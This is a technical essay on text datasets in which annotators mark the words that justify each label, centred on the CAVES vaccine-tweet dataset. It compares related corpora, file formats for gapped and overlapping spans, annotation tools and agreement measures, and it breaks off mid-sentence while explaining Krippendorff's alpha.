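When annotators choose their own labels, each mark comes from someone who thought the label was right. But coverage is uneven: some CAVES labels have marks from four people and others from two.

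The quality of the marks depends heavily on who makes them. Mechanical Turk records how often employers have accepted a worker's past tasks, and many researchers use this approval rate as a filter. When Chiang and Lee admitted workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the submissions for the common-sense questions had no marked words, even though the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. With a cutoff of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But at every cutoff, some admitted workers still did things like marking only the first word of a text, often "the" or "a". Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification didn't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee eventually ran ten trial tasks and selected good workers by hand.

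Kutlu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used no filters, partly because filters exclude people who could do the work well, and still got accurate judgments. The difference may come from the task. Their workers had to find and paste a two- or three-sentence passage, which is hard to fake without looking at the page, while ticking one word at random takes a second. They also measured the accuracy of the labels, so their results are little evidence of whether the excerpts were any good.

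Experts cost more but may allow for fewer annotators per text. In *ERASER*, one medical professional marked each medical document, which DeYoung and colleagues considered enough given the annotators' expertise. CAVES took a middle course, using educated non-specialists who could ask questions. That seems reasonable for tweets, where the main difficulty is telling the classes apart.

Chiang and Lee also checked the documentation of these choices for the seven datasets in *ERASER* and found that none had both detailed instructions and information about the annotators' qualifications. Three lacked the instructions and four lacked the qualifications. By that standard, CAVES is unusually well documented, even without a description of the tool.

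### The extra time

Estimates of the extra time vary widely, mostly because the tasks do.

| Study | What people marked | Time compared with labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | Several phrases per film review | About 2 times for three people, 4.5 for the fourth |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Words and phrases for the chosen label | About 2.5 times |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Words and phrases for both labels | About 3.8 times |
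| Kutlu and colleagues | One excerpt per web page | 29 seconds against 27, for experienced workers |

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that marks are worth collecting only if they help as much as having 2.5 times as many labelled texts. Participants who had to click on each word were significantly faster than those who could drag, but marked far fewer words.

The web-page result is the most encouraging, but the experienced workers, who did about half the work, were only 8% of the total. New workers were slower, and practice reduced the time for the excerpt task more gradually than the time for plain labelling. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that experienced workers have to find the relevant passage anyway, so copying it adds little time. Marking eight or nine phrases in a film review adds more, because each phrase takes a separate action.

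Nobody timed the CAVES annotators labeling tweets without marking words, so we don't know what share of their time the marking took. My guess is well below half, since tweets are short, most had only one or two labels, and the annotators had two months to get used to the task.

Zaidan and colleagues suggest another way to save time, which is to ask for marks only on the rarer classes, where a model has the fewest examples to learn from. In CAVES, that would have meant marking classes such as Religious and Country and skipping most of the 3,805 Side-effect tweets. But nobody could then check a model's reasons for the most common label.

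### Whether marking improves the labels

The best evidence that marking makes people label more carefully comes from the web-page study, where single workers' accuracy rose 15 points, to 80%, when they marked an excerpt. The gain was smaller but still clear when five workers voted, from 84% to 92%. One worker who marked an excerpt was nearly as accurate as five who did not.

Worker experience doesn't explain the gain. Kutlu and colleagues split the workers into inexperienced and experienced groups, using the 43% of their data that remained after a data loss. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, and the mix of the two groups was similar in both tasks.

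The film-review studies can't show much of an effect, because the labels were too easy. Participants in the study by Sullivan and colleagues were unanimous on six of the ten reviews under every condition. They also chose the label before seeing the marking screen. In the 2007 study, annotators matched the original labels on 92% to 97% of reviews. Any benefit should be largest where people are careless or the labels are difficult.

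The CAVES labels were difficult enough that the vote removed a large share of them, but every annotator had to mark words, so there is no group to compare with. Each additional label meant more marking, which may have discouraged annotators from adding labels they couldn't support, but also from adding a correct second label that took effort to justify. Testing this would require a group of annotators who label the same tweets without marking words.

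## Datasets with a rationale for each label

CAVES is one of several datasets with a separate rationale for each label. The others cover texts ranging from hospital records to propaganda. CAVES annotators chose a text's labels before marking the rationales, whereas in some of the other datasets, annotators marked and labeled individual phrases, and the text's labels followed from those.

### Marking words for a label already chosen

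RaFoLa is a collection of news articles that annotators checked for signs of forced labour, which is work people do against their will because of violence, threats or other exploitation. The labels are eleven indicators defined by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, such as debt bondage and withheld wages. The first release, in 2022, had 989 articles. According to a table of rationale datasets from Utrecht University, the annotators were two people aged 30 or over with master's degrees. The instructions asked them to mark the phrases or sentences that led them to see an indicator and supported their decision. Like the CAVES instructions, this mixes the cause of a decision with its justification.

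The second release has 2,800 articles from specialised sources such as the Traffik Analysis Hub, with rationales marked by researchers and domain experts. To train models on it, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Towards Explainable Multi-Label Text Classification*, turned each article's rationales into a grid with one row per indicator and one column per token, where a 1 means the token is part of that indicator's rationale. Rationales can overlap, because a token can have a 1 in more than one row, and they can be non-contiguous, because the 1s in a row can be far apart.

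Rationales for different labels are likely to overlap in RaFoLa because annotators could mark whole sentences. For example, a sentence reporting that an employer kept the workers' passports and never paid them supports two indicators of forced labour. An annotator who marks the whole sentence for both records two identical rationales. In a tweet, the same annotator would probably have marked a few words for each indicator.

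INAS consists of the titles and abstracts of 954 papers in invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. The labels are ten common hypotheses in the field, and a paper can address more than one. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and colleagues published the labels in 2022 and added marked spans for 750 of the abstracts in 2024, so the annotators were justifying labels that had already been assigned. The other 204 abstracts have labels only.

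### Labelling the phrases themselves

Propaganda researchers usually start by marking phrases, because their labels are techniques, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear, that appear at particular places in a text. Da San Martino and colleagues introduced a list of 18 techniques in 2019 for classifying both text fragments and sentences. SemEval, a yearly series of language processing competitions, merged the list into 14 techniques for English news in 2020, covered memes in 2021, and by 2023 was using 23 techniques for news in several languages. The ArPro dataset applied 23 techniques to Arabic news paragraphs in 2024.

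Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, use one list of 23 techniques to label about 48,000 Arabic and English news sentences, news paragraphs and social media posts. At least two annotators read each article independently, chose every technique that applied and marked the span of each occurrence. An expert then settled disagreements. Spans for different techniques can overlap.

A text in ProBel counts as propagandistic if it contains at least one technique, as 63.7% of the Arabic texts and 28.0% of the English ones do. The 23 labels offer less variety than one might expect, because at least one of the three most common techniques appears in 94.8% of the propagandistic Arabic texts and 67.0% of the propagandistic English ones.

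MDACE (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is a set of hospital records with evidence for each billing code. Its annotators were two teams of two professional coders, one coding hospital stays ("inpatient") and the other coding the fees of doctors and other providers ("professional-fee"). They also started from phrases, working through each patient's notes, highlighting a phrase and choosing a code for it from a box beside the text. The code book for diagnoses alone has about 69,000 codes, and the two teams used 1,024 and 734 different codes.

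Coders normally stop once they have enough evidence for a code. Cheng and colleagues let the inpatient team work that way, but asked the professional-fee team to mark all the evidence. The inpatient charts average 13 pieces of evidence for 11.3 codes, or 1.2 per code, and the professional-fee charts average 107 pieces for 31.4 codes, or 3.4 per code. The teams also followed different coding rules, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Marking all the evidence took more work, and the professional-fee team finished only 52 charts, against 302 for the inpatient team.

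The annotation tool could not join two separate phrases into one piece of evidence. When the relevant words were apart, coders either also marked the words in between or left out part of the evidence. This may also explain the nicotine record that puzzled Beckh and colleagues, since the coder had no way to link "in the distant past" to the mention of smoking. Another coder marked only "weakness" in "weakness in his lower extremities", but that was carelessness, because the phrase is unbroken. Cheng and colleagues corrected what they could, but expect that errors remain.

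The table compares these four datasets with CAVES. "Unlinked" means a label can have several spans, but annotators could not record that two of them belong together.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Who marked | Unit marked | Gaps | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVES | 9,921 tweets | 11 concerns and None | Four graduates per tweet, at an annotation firm | Keywords and short phrases | Yes | Yes |
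| RaFoLa | 989 news articles, later 2,800 | 11 indicators of forced labour | Two people with master's degrees, later researchers and domain experts | Phrases and sentences | Yes | Yes |
| INAS | 954 abstracts, 750 with marks | 10 hypotheses | Annotators in a second study, after the labels | Spans | No rule given | No rule given |
| MDACE | 302 inpatient and 52 professional-fee charts | 1,024 and 734 billing codes | Two professional coders per team | Phrases of about two tokens | Unlinked spans | Yes |
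| ProBel | About 48,000 short texts in Arabic and English | 23 propaganda techniques | At least two annotators, then an expert | Spans of any length | Unlinked spans | Yes |

### What each approach leaves out

For many texts the order makes no difference. For example, an annotator who starts from the phrases in the vaccine tweet would probably end up with the published marks.

The second annotator's version, "Russian ... vaccine", is harder to record. If spans can't be linked, she has to mark "vaccine" as a second piece of evidence for Country, though that word doesn't indicate a country by itself. She avoids this problem by starting from the label, because all the words she marks for Country then form a single rationale.

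Deriving labels from marked phrases also excludes any label that has no supporting words. MDACE has many such labels because the hospital had already assigned codes to the same patients. MDACE's coders found evidence for only 2,370 (45%) of the hospital's 5,250 codes on the inpatient charts. Over 37% of the hospital stays had no operative notes, which accounts for a third of the codes without evidence. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changes in coding rules explain some of the rest, but they can't check this. They kept the unsupported codes and added 1,044 that their own coders had found, so 2,880 of the 6,294 codes on the inpatient charts have no marked words.

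Under the ProBel rule, a single doubtful span can also change a paragraph's label from neutral to propagandistic. For example, a journalist might quote a politician's insult to criticise it. If an annotator marks the insult as name-calling, the whole paragraph is labelled propagandistic, unless the guidelines make an exception for quotations. Someone who judged the paragraph as a whole could decide that it isn't propaganda.

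Starting from the label has drawbacks too. The annotator needs to mark only enough words to support her choice, so the marks are a poor guide to how often a concern comes up. A tweet that mentions blood clots three times gets the label Side-effect once, and she may mark one mention or all of them. ProBel annotators marked a span for every occurrence, so a researcher can count them. A text can also have a label without marks or marks without a label, as 204 abstracts in INAS do.

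Neither approach explains why a text has no label. CAVES at least has an explicit None label, whereas a text without spans looks the same whether the annotator found nothing to mark or missed something.

Asking annotators about every unit of the text solves this problem but takes more work. *AIMS.au* (2025) is a dataset of statements that companies publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. Hired workers labelled more than 800,000 sentences as relevant or irrelevant to the Act's requirements, so somebody judged each "irrelevant" sentence. Labelling every statement in full was too much work, so they answered three of the eleven questions for 5,670 statements, but the other eight only for 4,657 statements of less than 15 pages. Sentences are also too coarse a unit for texts as short as tweets.

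### Was CAVES the first?

In their abstract, Poddar and colleagues call CAVES the first multi-label classification dataset with explanations for each label. In the body of the paper, they add that this is to the best of their knowledge, and they compare CAVES with ERASER and HateXplain. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a dataset of this kind appeared eleven years earlier.

Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, used reports that flight crews and other aviation staff voluntarily send to a NASA safety system. A report can have several of 14 causes, such as bad weather, tiredness or time pressure. One of the researchers and a student went through the same 100 reports. For each cause they identified, they looked for a fragment of text that indicated it, following the 2007 film-review instructions to mark enough but not everything. The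 researcher then marked another 1,133 reports alone. The 1,233 reports contain 5,482 marked fragments, and anyone can download them from *ASRS Reports Annotated With Annotator Rationales*.

These are rationales for each label in the same sense as in CAVES. They also separate causes that pooling the marks would have confused. For example, the most common fragment is "busy" for Preoccupation and "very busy" for Taskload.

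One could discount the aviation reports because Abedin and colleagues wanted rationales only to train better classifiers. They marked none of the 1,000 reports in their test set, so researchers can't use those reports to check whether a model gives the right reason for each cause. If "provides explanations" means that a dataset can be used to judge a model's explanations, the aviation data don't qualify as published, although a researcher could set aside some of the marked reports for testing.

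That argument doesn't work against CodiEsp, which came two years before CAVES and has explanation as one of its stated purposes. CodiEsp is a set of 1,000 clinical cases in Spanish that Miranda-Escalada, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues used for a competition, described in *Overview of automatic clinical coding* (2020). Professionals assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to the cases. They also marked the words that support each code, according to *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, a later study that tested language models on the corpus.

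It also undercuts the claim by Cheng and colleagues that MDACE (2023) was the first public dataset with evidence for medical codes. *Code Like Humans* (2025) makes the narrower claim that MDACE was the first with token-level evidence for *long* clinical notes and a very large set of codes. That is easier to defend, since an inpatient chart in MDACE averages 19,372 tokens.

Whether the propaganda corpora count as having rationales depends on the definition. If a rationale is any set of words attached to one of a text's labels, the 2019 fragments qualify, because a sentence can contain several techniques, each with its own words. If it must be an annotator's reason for a label given to the whole text, they don't, because the annotators were labelling phrases. The first definition seems more useful to someone choosing training data, since both kinds of dataset provide a text, its labels and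 the words for each label. The second fits the phrase "explanations for each of the labels" better.

The court cases are a weaker precedent, although they combine several labels with rationales. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) collected about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights for *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. Each case is labeled with the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant says a state violated. There are 40 possible articles, and cases average fewer than two. The rationales are whole paragraphs, because each judgment lists the facts in numbered paragraphs and the judges refer to them by number.

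A program produced most of the rationales in that dataset by searching each judgment for references such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4" and treating the cited paragraphs as support for the allegations. The references don't name the article they bear on, so each case has one pooled set of paragraphs.

A lawyer with experience of the court marked 50 cases by hand. He first chose which of four articles the applicant should have relied on, then selected the paragraphs that clearly pointed to them. This could have produced a separate rationale for each article, but the printed examples show all the marked paragraphs in one colour, and the models choose a single set of paragraphs per case. His labels differ slightly from the official ones. He sometimes chose an extra article, explaining that applicants often leave out complaints they can't prove, so some of the paragraphs he marked may support an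 allegation the applicant didn't make.

The Utrecht table has one more early dataset, which is more like CAVES. In 2021, Hayati and colleagues asked online workers which styles they saw in a text, such as politeness or a particular emotion, and had them highlight the words that gave them that impression. The dataset has only 500 texts, some of them tweets, and is about a twentieth of the size of CAVES.

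So the claim is false for multi-label texts in general, whether the marks are used for training or for checking explanations. It is probably true for large collections of social media posts in which annotators justified each label they chose. RaFoLa, from the same year, contains news articles instead. Poddar and colleagues also claim to have built the first large dataset of posts labelled with specific concerns about vaccines, and none of these earlier datasets is a counterexample.

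## Recording spans that have gaps or overlap

For the vaccine tweet, the second annotator chose "Russian ... vaccine" (words 5 and 9) for Country and "Trump vaccine" (words 8 and 9) for Political. The Country rationale has a gap, and both rationales include "vaccine". Some common file formats keep all of this information, and others lose part of it.

### One tweet in three formats

The most direct record is a list of start and end positions, counted in characters from the beginning of the text. brat, a free annotation tool, counts from 0 and gives the position just after a span's last character as its end. In the tweet, "Russian" runs from 14 to 21, "Trump vaccine" from 28 to 41, and "vaccine" on its own from 34 to 41. brat keeps the marks in a separate file from the text, with one line per annotation. Since version 1.3, a line can hold several pairs of positions separated by semicolons:

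| ID | Label | Positions | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Political | 28 41 | Trump vaccine |
| T2 | Country | 14 21;34 41 | Russian vaccine |

brat's documentation uses the phrase "North and South America" to illustrate this. "North America" gets two pairs of positions and "South America" gets one, and both include the word "America", just as both rationales here include "vaccine".

A second option is a label-by-token matrix like the one for forced labour, which can record both the gap and the overlap. A full matrix for CAVES would have 11 rows, one per concern, and nine of them would contain only zeros for this tweet.

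The third format comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places, diseases and so on in a text. Each word gets one tag: B if it begins an entity, I if it is a later word inside one, and O if it is outside all of them. The B and I tags also include the type of entity, or in this case the label.

| Word | I | wont | take | a | Russian | nor | a | Trump | vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
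| Mask, Political | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask, Country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tags, published marks | O | O | O | O | B-Country | O | O | B-Political | I-Political |
| Tags, second annotator | O | O | O | O | B-Country | O | O | B-Political | I-Political *and* Country? |

*An Effective Transition-based Model for Discontinuous NER* (Dai, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) points out that these tags assume that a word belongs to at most one entity and that the words of an entity are adjacent. The published marks meet both conditions, but the second annotator's marks meet neither, and the tags can record only one of word 9's two labels.

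Giving each label its own row of tags fixes the overlap but not the gap. In the Country row, a B on "vaccine" would start a new span, while an I would continue from the word directly before it, "Trump", which is outside the Country rationale. Neither tag connects word 9 to word 5.

One workaround is to replace each gapped span with the shortest unbroken span that covers it, then merge any spans that overlap. In the tweet, this would turn the Country rationale into "Russian nor a Trump vaccine" and then merge it with the Political one. Dai and colleagues used this method to train an ordinary tagging model on data with gapped entities, and the model found none of the gapped entities in their tests.

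### Interrupted phrases and separate clues

"Russian ... vaccine" is a single phrase with other words in the middle. "Vaccine" belongs in the Country rationale only because it goes with "Russian".

A gap can also separate two clues that each support the label. One CAVES tweet labelled Side-effect begins with "53 dead in Gibraltar" and ends with "Vaccine Deaths". If an annotator marks "53 dead" and "Vaccine Deaths", either span alone would give a reader a reason for the label.

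In a mask, both cases are a row with two separate runs of 1s. This matters when someone compares a model's rationale with the human one. If a model returns only "vaccine" for Country, it shares one of two words with the second annotator, so the IoU is 0.5. If it returns only "Vaccine Deaths" for Side-effect, it shares two of four words, and the IoU is again 0.5. The scores are equal even though "Vaccine Deaths" is a good reason for its label and "vaccine" alone does not explain Country.

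A list of positions can distinguish an interrupted phrase from independent clues if it groups the positions. In brat, an annotator could put both parts of an interrupted phrase on one line and each independent clue on its own line. The instructions would have to include this rule, or annotators would each follow their own habits.

Combining several people's marks, as Poddar and colleagues did, can also create gaps that no annotator intended. If one annotator marked "53 dead" and another "Vaccine Deaths", the combined rationale has a gap even though each marked an unbroken span. The only way to tell these gaps from deliberate ones is to keep each annotator's separate marks.

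### How entity recognition handles gaps

Researchers in medical text processing have worked on spans with gaps for longer, because a symptom's name is often split. "Muscle pain and fatigue" contains "muscle pain" and "muscle fatigue", and the words "pain and" separate the two parts of the second name. Dai and colleagues argue that the parts must be grouped because together they can mean something that they don't mean separately. For example, "left atrium dilated" has its own entry in a standard medical vocabulary, separate from the entries for "left atrium" and "dilated".

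About one entity in ten has a gap in CADEC, a dataset of patients' forum posts about medicines, and in ShARe 13 and ShARe 14, two sets of clinical notes. Around 95% of those entities have exactly two parts, and the gaps average just over three words. In CADEC, 88% of the gapped entities share words with another entity, compared with about half in the clinical notes. So gaps and overlaps often occur together, as they do in the second annotator's spans.

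An early solution was to add more tags. Words shared by several entities are tagged BH or IH (for "head"), and words that belong to only one gapped entity are tagged BD or ID (for "discontinuous body"). "Muscle pain and fatigue" becomes BH, I, O, BD. But the tags would be the same if "muscle" were also an entity by itself, so a program can't always recover the original entities from them. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt this method, it also did badly at finding gapped entities, with an exact-match F1 between 0.02 and 0.19 on the three datasets.

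Their own model produces a list of actions instead of tags. It reads the words in order and either discards each one or puts it on a pile, and it can then join the top two items on the pile. Applied to the second annotator's marks, the actions would be:

1. Discard every word except "Russian", "Trump" and "vaccine", and put those three on the pile in order.
2. Join "Trump" and "vaccine", but keep a copy of "vaccine" on the pile.
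3. Output "Trump vaccine" as Political.
4. Join "Russian" and the remaining "vaccine".
5. Output "Russian vaccine" as Country.

Any such list converts back into only one set of entities. On gapped entities, the model's F1 was 0.38 to 0.53, much better than with the extra tags, but it still missed more than half of them. It did worst on crossed combinations. "Joint and Muscle Pain / Stiffness" contains four entities, and none of the tested models recovered all four.

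Li, Fei and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Named Entity Recognition as Word-Word Relation Classification*, describe a method called W2NER, which labels pairs of words. One type of link connects each word of an entity to the next word of the same entity, even if other words come between them. The other type connects the entity's last word back to its first and records the entity's type. The second annotator's marks need four links:

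| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | Russian | vaccine |
| Next word | Trump | vaccine |
| Last to first, Country | vaccine | Russian |
| Last to first, Political | vaccine | Trump |

Li and colleagues explain why both types of link are necessary with a five-word sequence, A to E, that contains the entities ACD and BCE. The next-word links, A to C, B to C, C to D and C to E, give four candidates: ACD, ACE, BCD and BCE. The links from an entity's last word back to its first, D to A and E to B, show that only ACD and BCE are real. Removing next-word links lowered the model's F1 by 0.04 on CADEC, from 0.73, and by less than 0.01 on two datasets without gapped entities.

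This scheme can also represent both kinds of gap. "Russian ... vaccine" is one chain of links, while "53 dead" and "Vaccine Deaths" would be two chains, each with its own Side-effect link.

Rationales don't always need a scheme this complex. When a sentence contains several symptoms, software has to work out which words belong to which symptom, but a CAVES tweet has only one rationale per label, so every 1 in the Country row belongs to the Country rationale. Separate masks for each label don't record whether the marked parts form one phrase or several clues, but someone who only wants to highlight the words or train a classifier on them can probably do without that information.

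Gaps remain difficult for newer models. In *GapDNER*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise gaps as a type of span. It scored 0.74 on CADEC and 0.83 on each set of clinical notes, less than 0.01 above the best earlier methods. These scores cover all entities, most of which are unbroken. *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that small language models recognise most entities nested inside others but do poorly on gapped ones, and that no output format solved the problem.

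Yang and colleagues found that the models they compared did badly on gaps of more than five words and on gaps of a single word. They suggest that a model easily mistakes an entity with a one-word gap for an unbroken one. Dai and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suspect that annotators overlook very short gaps. They found that CADEC's annotators sometimes left words such as "mildly" out of a symptom but more often included them. Annotators marking rationales could easily do the same, since dragging across one extra word is quicker than making two selections.

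### Links between complete phrases

Sometimes two phrases each make sense alone but justify a label only together. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduces SpanEx, a dataset for this case. Its 7,071 examples come from two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and deciding whether evidence supports a claim.

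Three professional annotators worked on each example in brat. Given the correct label, they marked pairs of unbroken spans, one from each part of the input, and classified each pair as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a more general term, as "a couple" is for "two married people"). For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", which is labelled a contradiction, an annotator would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking", both as antonyms. She would then link the smaller units, such as "running" and "walking".

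A mask could mark all of these words but not show which ones contradict each other. The link types also allow automatic checks. For instance, a contradiction must have at least one antonym link. The researchers sent examples that broke such rules back to be corrected.

The drawback of linking spans is that annotators have to agree on both ends of a link. In the sentence-pair task, all three annotators marked exactly the same pair for only about 24% of the larger linked pairs. Counting pairs as the same if they share at least one word at each end raises this to about 65%. Annotators agreed much more on the type of link, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) for pairs that all three had marked identically.

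Typed links make the most sense for labels that describe a relation between two texts. A CAVES label describes a concern in a single tweet, and simply grouping "Russian" with "vaccine" would record everything the second annotator meant.

### What annotation tools allow

Unbroken spans are much easier for software to handle than arbitrary sets of words because there are fewer of them. A nine-word tweet has 45 possible unbroken spans and 511 possible sets of words. A 30-word tweet has 465 unbroken spans and more than a billion sets of words, which are too many to check one by one in practice.

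Gaps affect which rationales a model can learn. The *Span Categorization* documentation for Prodigy, a commercial annotation tool, describes a model that scores a list of suggested spans, typically every unbroken span of 1 to 10 words. A rationale with a gap is never on this list. Prodigy can warn annotators when they mark a span that isn't on the list.

Prodigy's standard mode for marking entities doesn't allow overlaps. In a support forum thread, *Custom recipe for Annotating Overlapping Spans*, the developers explain that the mode is designed for models with one tag per word, which couldn't use overlapping spans, and that overlaps are hard to display clearly. Version 1.11 added a mode that allows overlaps, but each span it exports has one start and one end. A span with a gap, such as "Russian ... vaccine", would become two Country spans, recorded the same way as two independent clues.

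Linking the two spans would help, but Prodigy may not allow it if they overlap. In March 2023, a user reported in *annotating entities with overlapping spans and their relations* that only the longest span was left when they opened overlapping spans in the mode for drawing links. The reply was that Prodigy did not support overlapping spans in that mode.

| Tool | Gap within one annotation | Overlapping annotations | Links between annotations |
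|---|---|---|---|
| brat, version 1.3 or later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prodigy, entity mode | No | No | Yes |
| Prodigy, span mode | No | Yes | Not for overlapping spans (2023) |

When a tool doesn't allow gaps in a span, annotators have to change their marks, as the MDACE coders did, and the finished dataset doesn't show where this happened. A project team can test its tool in a few minutes by marking "Russian ... vaccine" and checking the exported file.

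### Marks that move or change

Software can produce wrong masks when it converts marks into tokens, even if the marks are recorded in a good format. Some models attach the space before a word to the word's token, so the token for "Russian" starts at character 13 instead of 14. If the software accepts only tokens that lie entirely within the mark, it drops the word. If it accepts any token that overlaps the mark, it can add the next word when the annotator accidentally selected a trailing space. Trimming spaces from the marks first and then accepting every token that overlaps them avoids both errors. Another approach is to work with whole words, as Li and colleagues do. They split words into pieces for their language model, then combine the pieces into one representation per word before predicting any links.

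An emoji can shift every mark after it. GateNLP's *Basic Document Representation* has a field for how a file counts characters, because Python and Java count them differently. Many emoji count as one character in Python and two in Java. If the vaccine tweet began with a syringe emoji and a space, "Russian" would start at 16 in Python and 17 in Java. A Python program reading the Java positions would highlight "ussian" and the space after it.

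Editing the text can also make the saved positions wrong. Researchers who replace usernames with a placeholder to protect privacy, for example, have to adjust the positions of all later marks. brat saves the marked words beside their positions, so a program can find errors by checking those words against the text at each position.

Storing only the marked words creates a different problem when a word occurs more than once. The Gibraltar tweet contains both "COVID deaths" and "Vaccine Deaths". If the file records only "deaths", a search that ignores case finds both, and nobody can tell which one the annotator marked.

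File conversion can also add false gaps or remove links. brat splits a span that runs past the end of a line, so an unbroken rationale can look like two pieces. EDS-NLP, a software library for clinical notes, rejoins such pieces by default but ignores links between annotations when it loads brat files, according to its *edsnlp.data.standoff* documentation. A project that records "Russian ... vaccine" as two linked spans would therefore lose the connection.

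### How readers judged gapped rationales

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers can use rationales with gaps, as part of a project on models that classify a text from a short extract. One model scores every word for importance. A program then selects either the unbroken stretch with the highest total score or the highest-scoring words wherever they are, and a second model classifies the text from that selection alone.

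In the reader study, people took the place of the second model. Jain and colleagues randomly chose 100 film reviews and 100 examples from a reading test, where the task is to judge from a passage whether an answer to a question is true. They compared extracts from their own method, from an earlier method by Lei and colleagues, and from random selection, each in an unbroken and a gapped version. The extracts contained about 30% of each film review and 20% of each passage. They also included the words that people had marked.

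Three crowd workers saw each extract without the rest of the text. They chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the extract's readability from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy of the majority label and the average ratings.

| Extract | Film reviews: correct | Confidence | Ease | Reading test: correct | Confidence | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.44 | 3.82 | 87% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
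| Random, unbroken | 84% | 3.18 | 3.80 | 65% | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, gapped | 65% | 2.09 | 2.07 | 58% | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, unbroken | 88% | 3.39 | 4.17 | 57% | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, gapped | 84% | 2.97 | 2.90 | 66% | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Jain and colleagues, unbroken | 92% | 3.31 | 3.88 | 69% | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| Jain and colleagues, gapped | 87% | 3.23 | 3.63 | 65% | 2.60 | 2.50 |

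In all six comparisons, readers found the unbroken version easier to read, usually by more than a point, and were more confident. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Unbroken extracts did better in five of the six comparisons, but apart from random selection on the film reviews, the differences were between 4 and 9 points. With only 100 texts per condition, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

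This is good evidence about showing scattered words to readers, and Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, cite it to explain why researchers encourage models to select adjacent words. But it is weak evidence on whether to let annotators leave gaps. A program chose the words in the gapped extracts one at a time, with no attempt to form phrases, whereas a person who marks "Russian ... vaccine" skips the words in between for a reason.

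The closest evidence in the study is the row for words marked by people, though Jain and colleagues did not separate gapped rationales from unbroken ones. People usually mark several separate phrases in a film review, so most of those rationales probably had gaps. Readers still chose the right label 99% of the time and found them about as easy to read as a random unbroken passage. Measuring the effect of the gaps would require comparing gapped and unbroken rationales from the same annotators.

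The study also doesn't cover rationales shown as most people would see them, highlighted within the full tweet. A moderator or the tweet's author who sees words 5 and 9 highlighted can use the words between them to understand the marked ones.

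## Measuring agreement and combining several annotators' marks

Two to four people marked the words for each CAVES label, but the finished dataset has one rationale per label. Someone therefore had to decide what to do with words that only some annotators had marked. Suppose three annotators give the vaccine tweet the label Country. A made the published mark. B, the invented annotator from earlier sections, marked "Russian ... vaccine". C, also invented, meant to mark the same words as B but dragged across "Trump" as well.

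| Annotator | Words marked for Country | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Russian |
| B | 5, 9 | Russian ... vaccine |
| C | 5, 8, 9 | Russian ... Trump vaccine |

### Intersection over union

IoU is the number of words that two rationales share divided by the number that appear in either. A and B share one of two words, so their IoU is 1/2. It is 2/3 for B and C, and 1/3 for A and C. The mean of the three pairs is 1/2.

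There are several ways to extend IoU to a whole group. One is to divide the number of words that everybody marked by the number that anybody marked, which gives 1/3 here because "Russian" is the only word all three annotators marked. Poddar and colleagues instead divided the number of words that at least two annotators marked by the number that anybody marked. "Russian" and "vaccine" both qualify, so the result is 2/3. With only two annotators, all of these calculations give the same number.

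Poddar and colleagues report complete overlap, by their measure, in more than 60% of the CAVES tweets, and take this as a sign of good agreement. For a label with two voters, complete overlap means identical marks, but with three or four voters it means only that nobody marked a word alone. If three annotators marked "Russian Trump", "Trump vaccine" and "Russian vaccine", the score would be 1, though no two of them marked the same words and each pair's IoU is 1/3. The score would also be 1 if two people marked only "Russian" and two marked only "vaccine", though no word was marked by all four.

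The measure also leaves out annotators who didn't choose the label. If a fourth person, D, sees no objection to a country in the tweet and marks nothing for Country, the score is still 2/3. Counting D's empty rationale would cut the mean pairwise IoU from 1/2 to 1/4. Whether D should count is debatable, since she disagrees about the label and not about its words. But the 60% figure covers only agreement among people who agreed on the label.

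Tweets labelled None are a smaller problem. They have no marked words, so their overlap is zero divided by zero. Poddar and colleagues don't say whether they left these tweets out. They make up 6.3% of the dataset, so counting them as complete overlap would raise the figure by several points.

### Correcting for chance

Most words in a tweet are unmarked, so counting the words on which two annotators agree makes them look far too consistent. If two people each mark one word of a 30-word tweet and choose different words, they still agree on 28 of the 30 words, or 93%, because both left those words unmarked. Intersection over union (IoU) ignores words that nobody marked, so it gives 0. But IoU does not correct for chance, so two people who each mark most of a short tweet at random will get a high score because they share many words.

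Krippendorff's alpha does allow for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, gives the formula as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For A, B and C, each word is a yes-or-no question:

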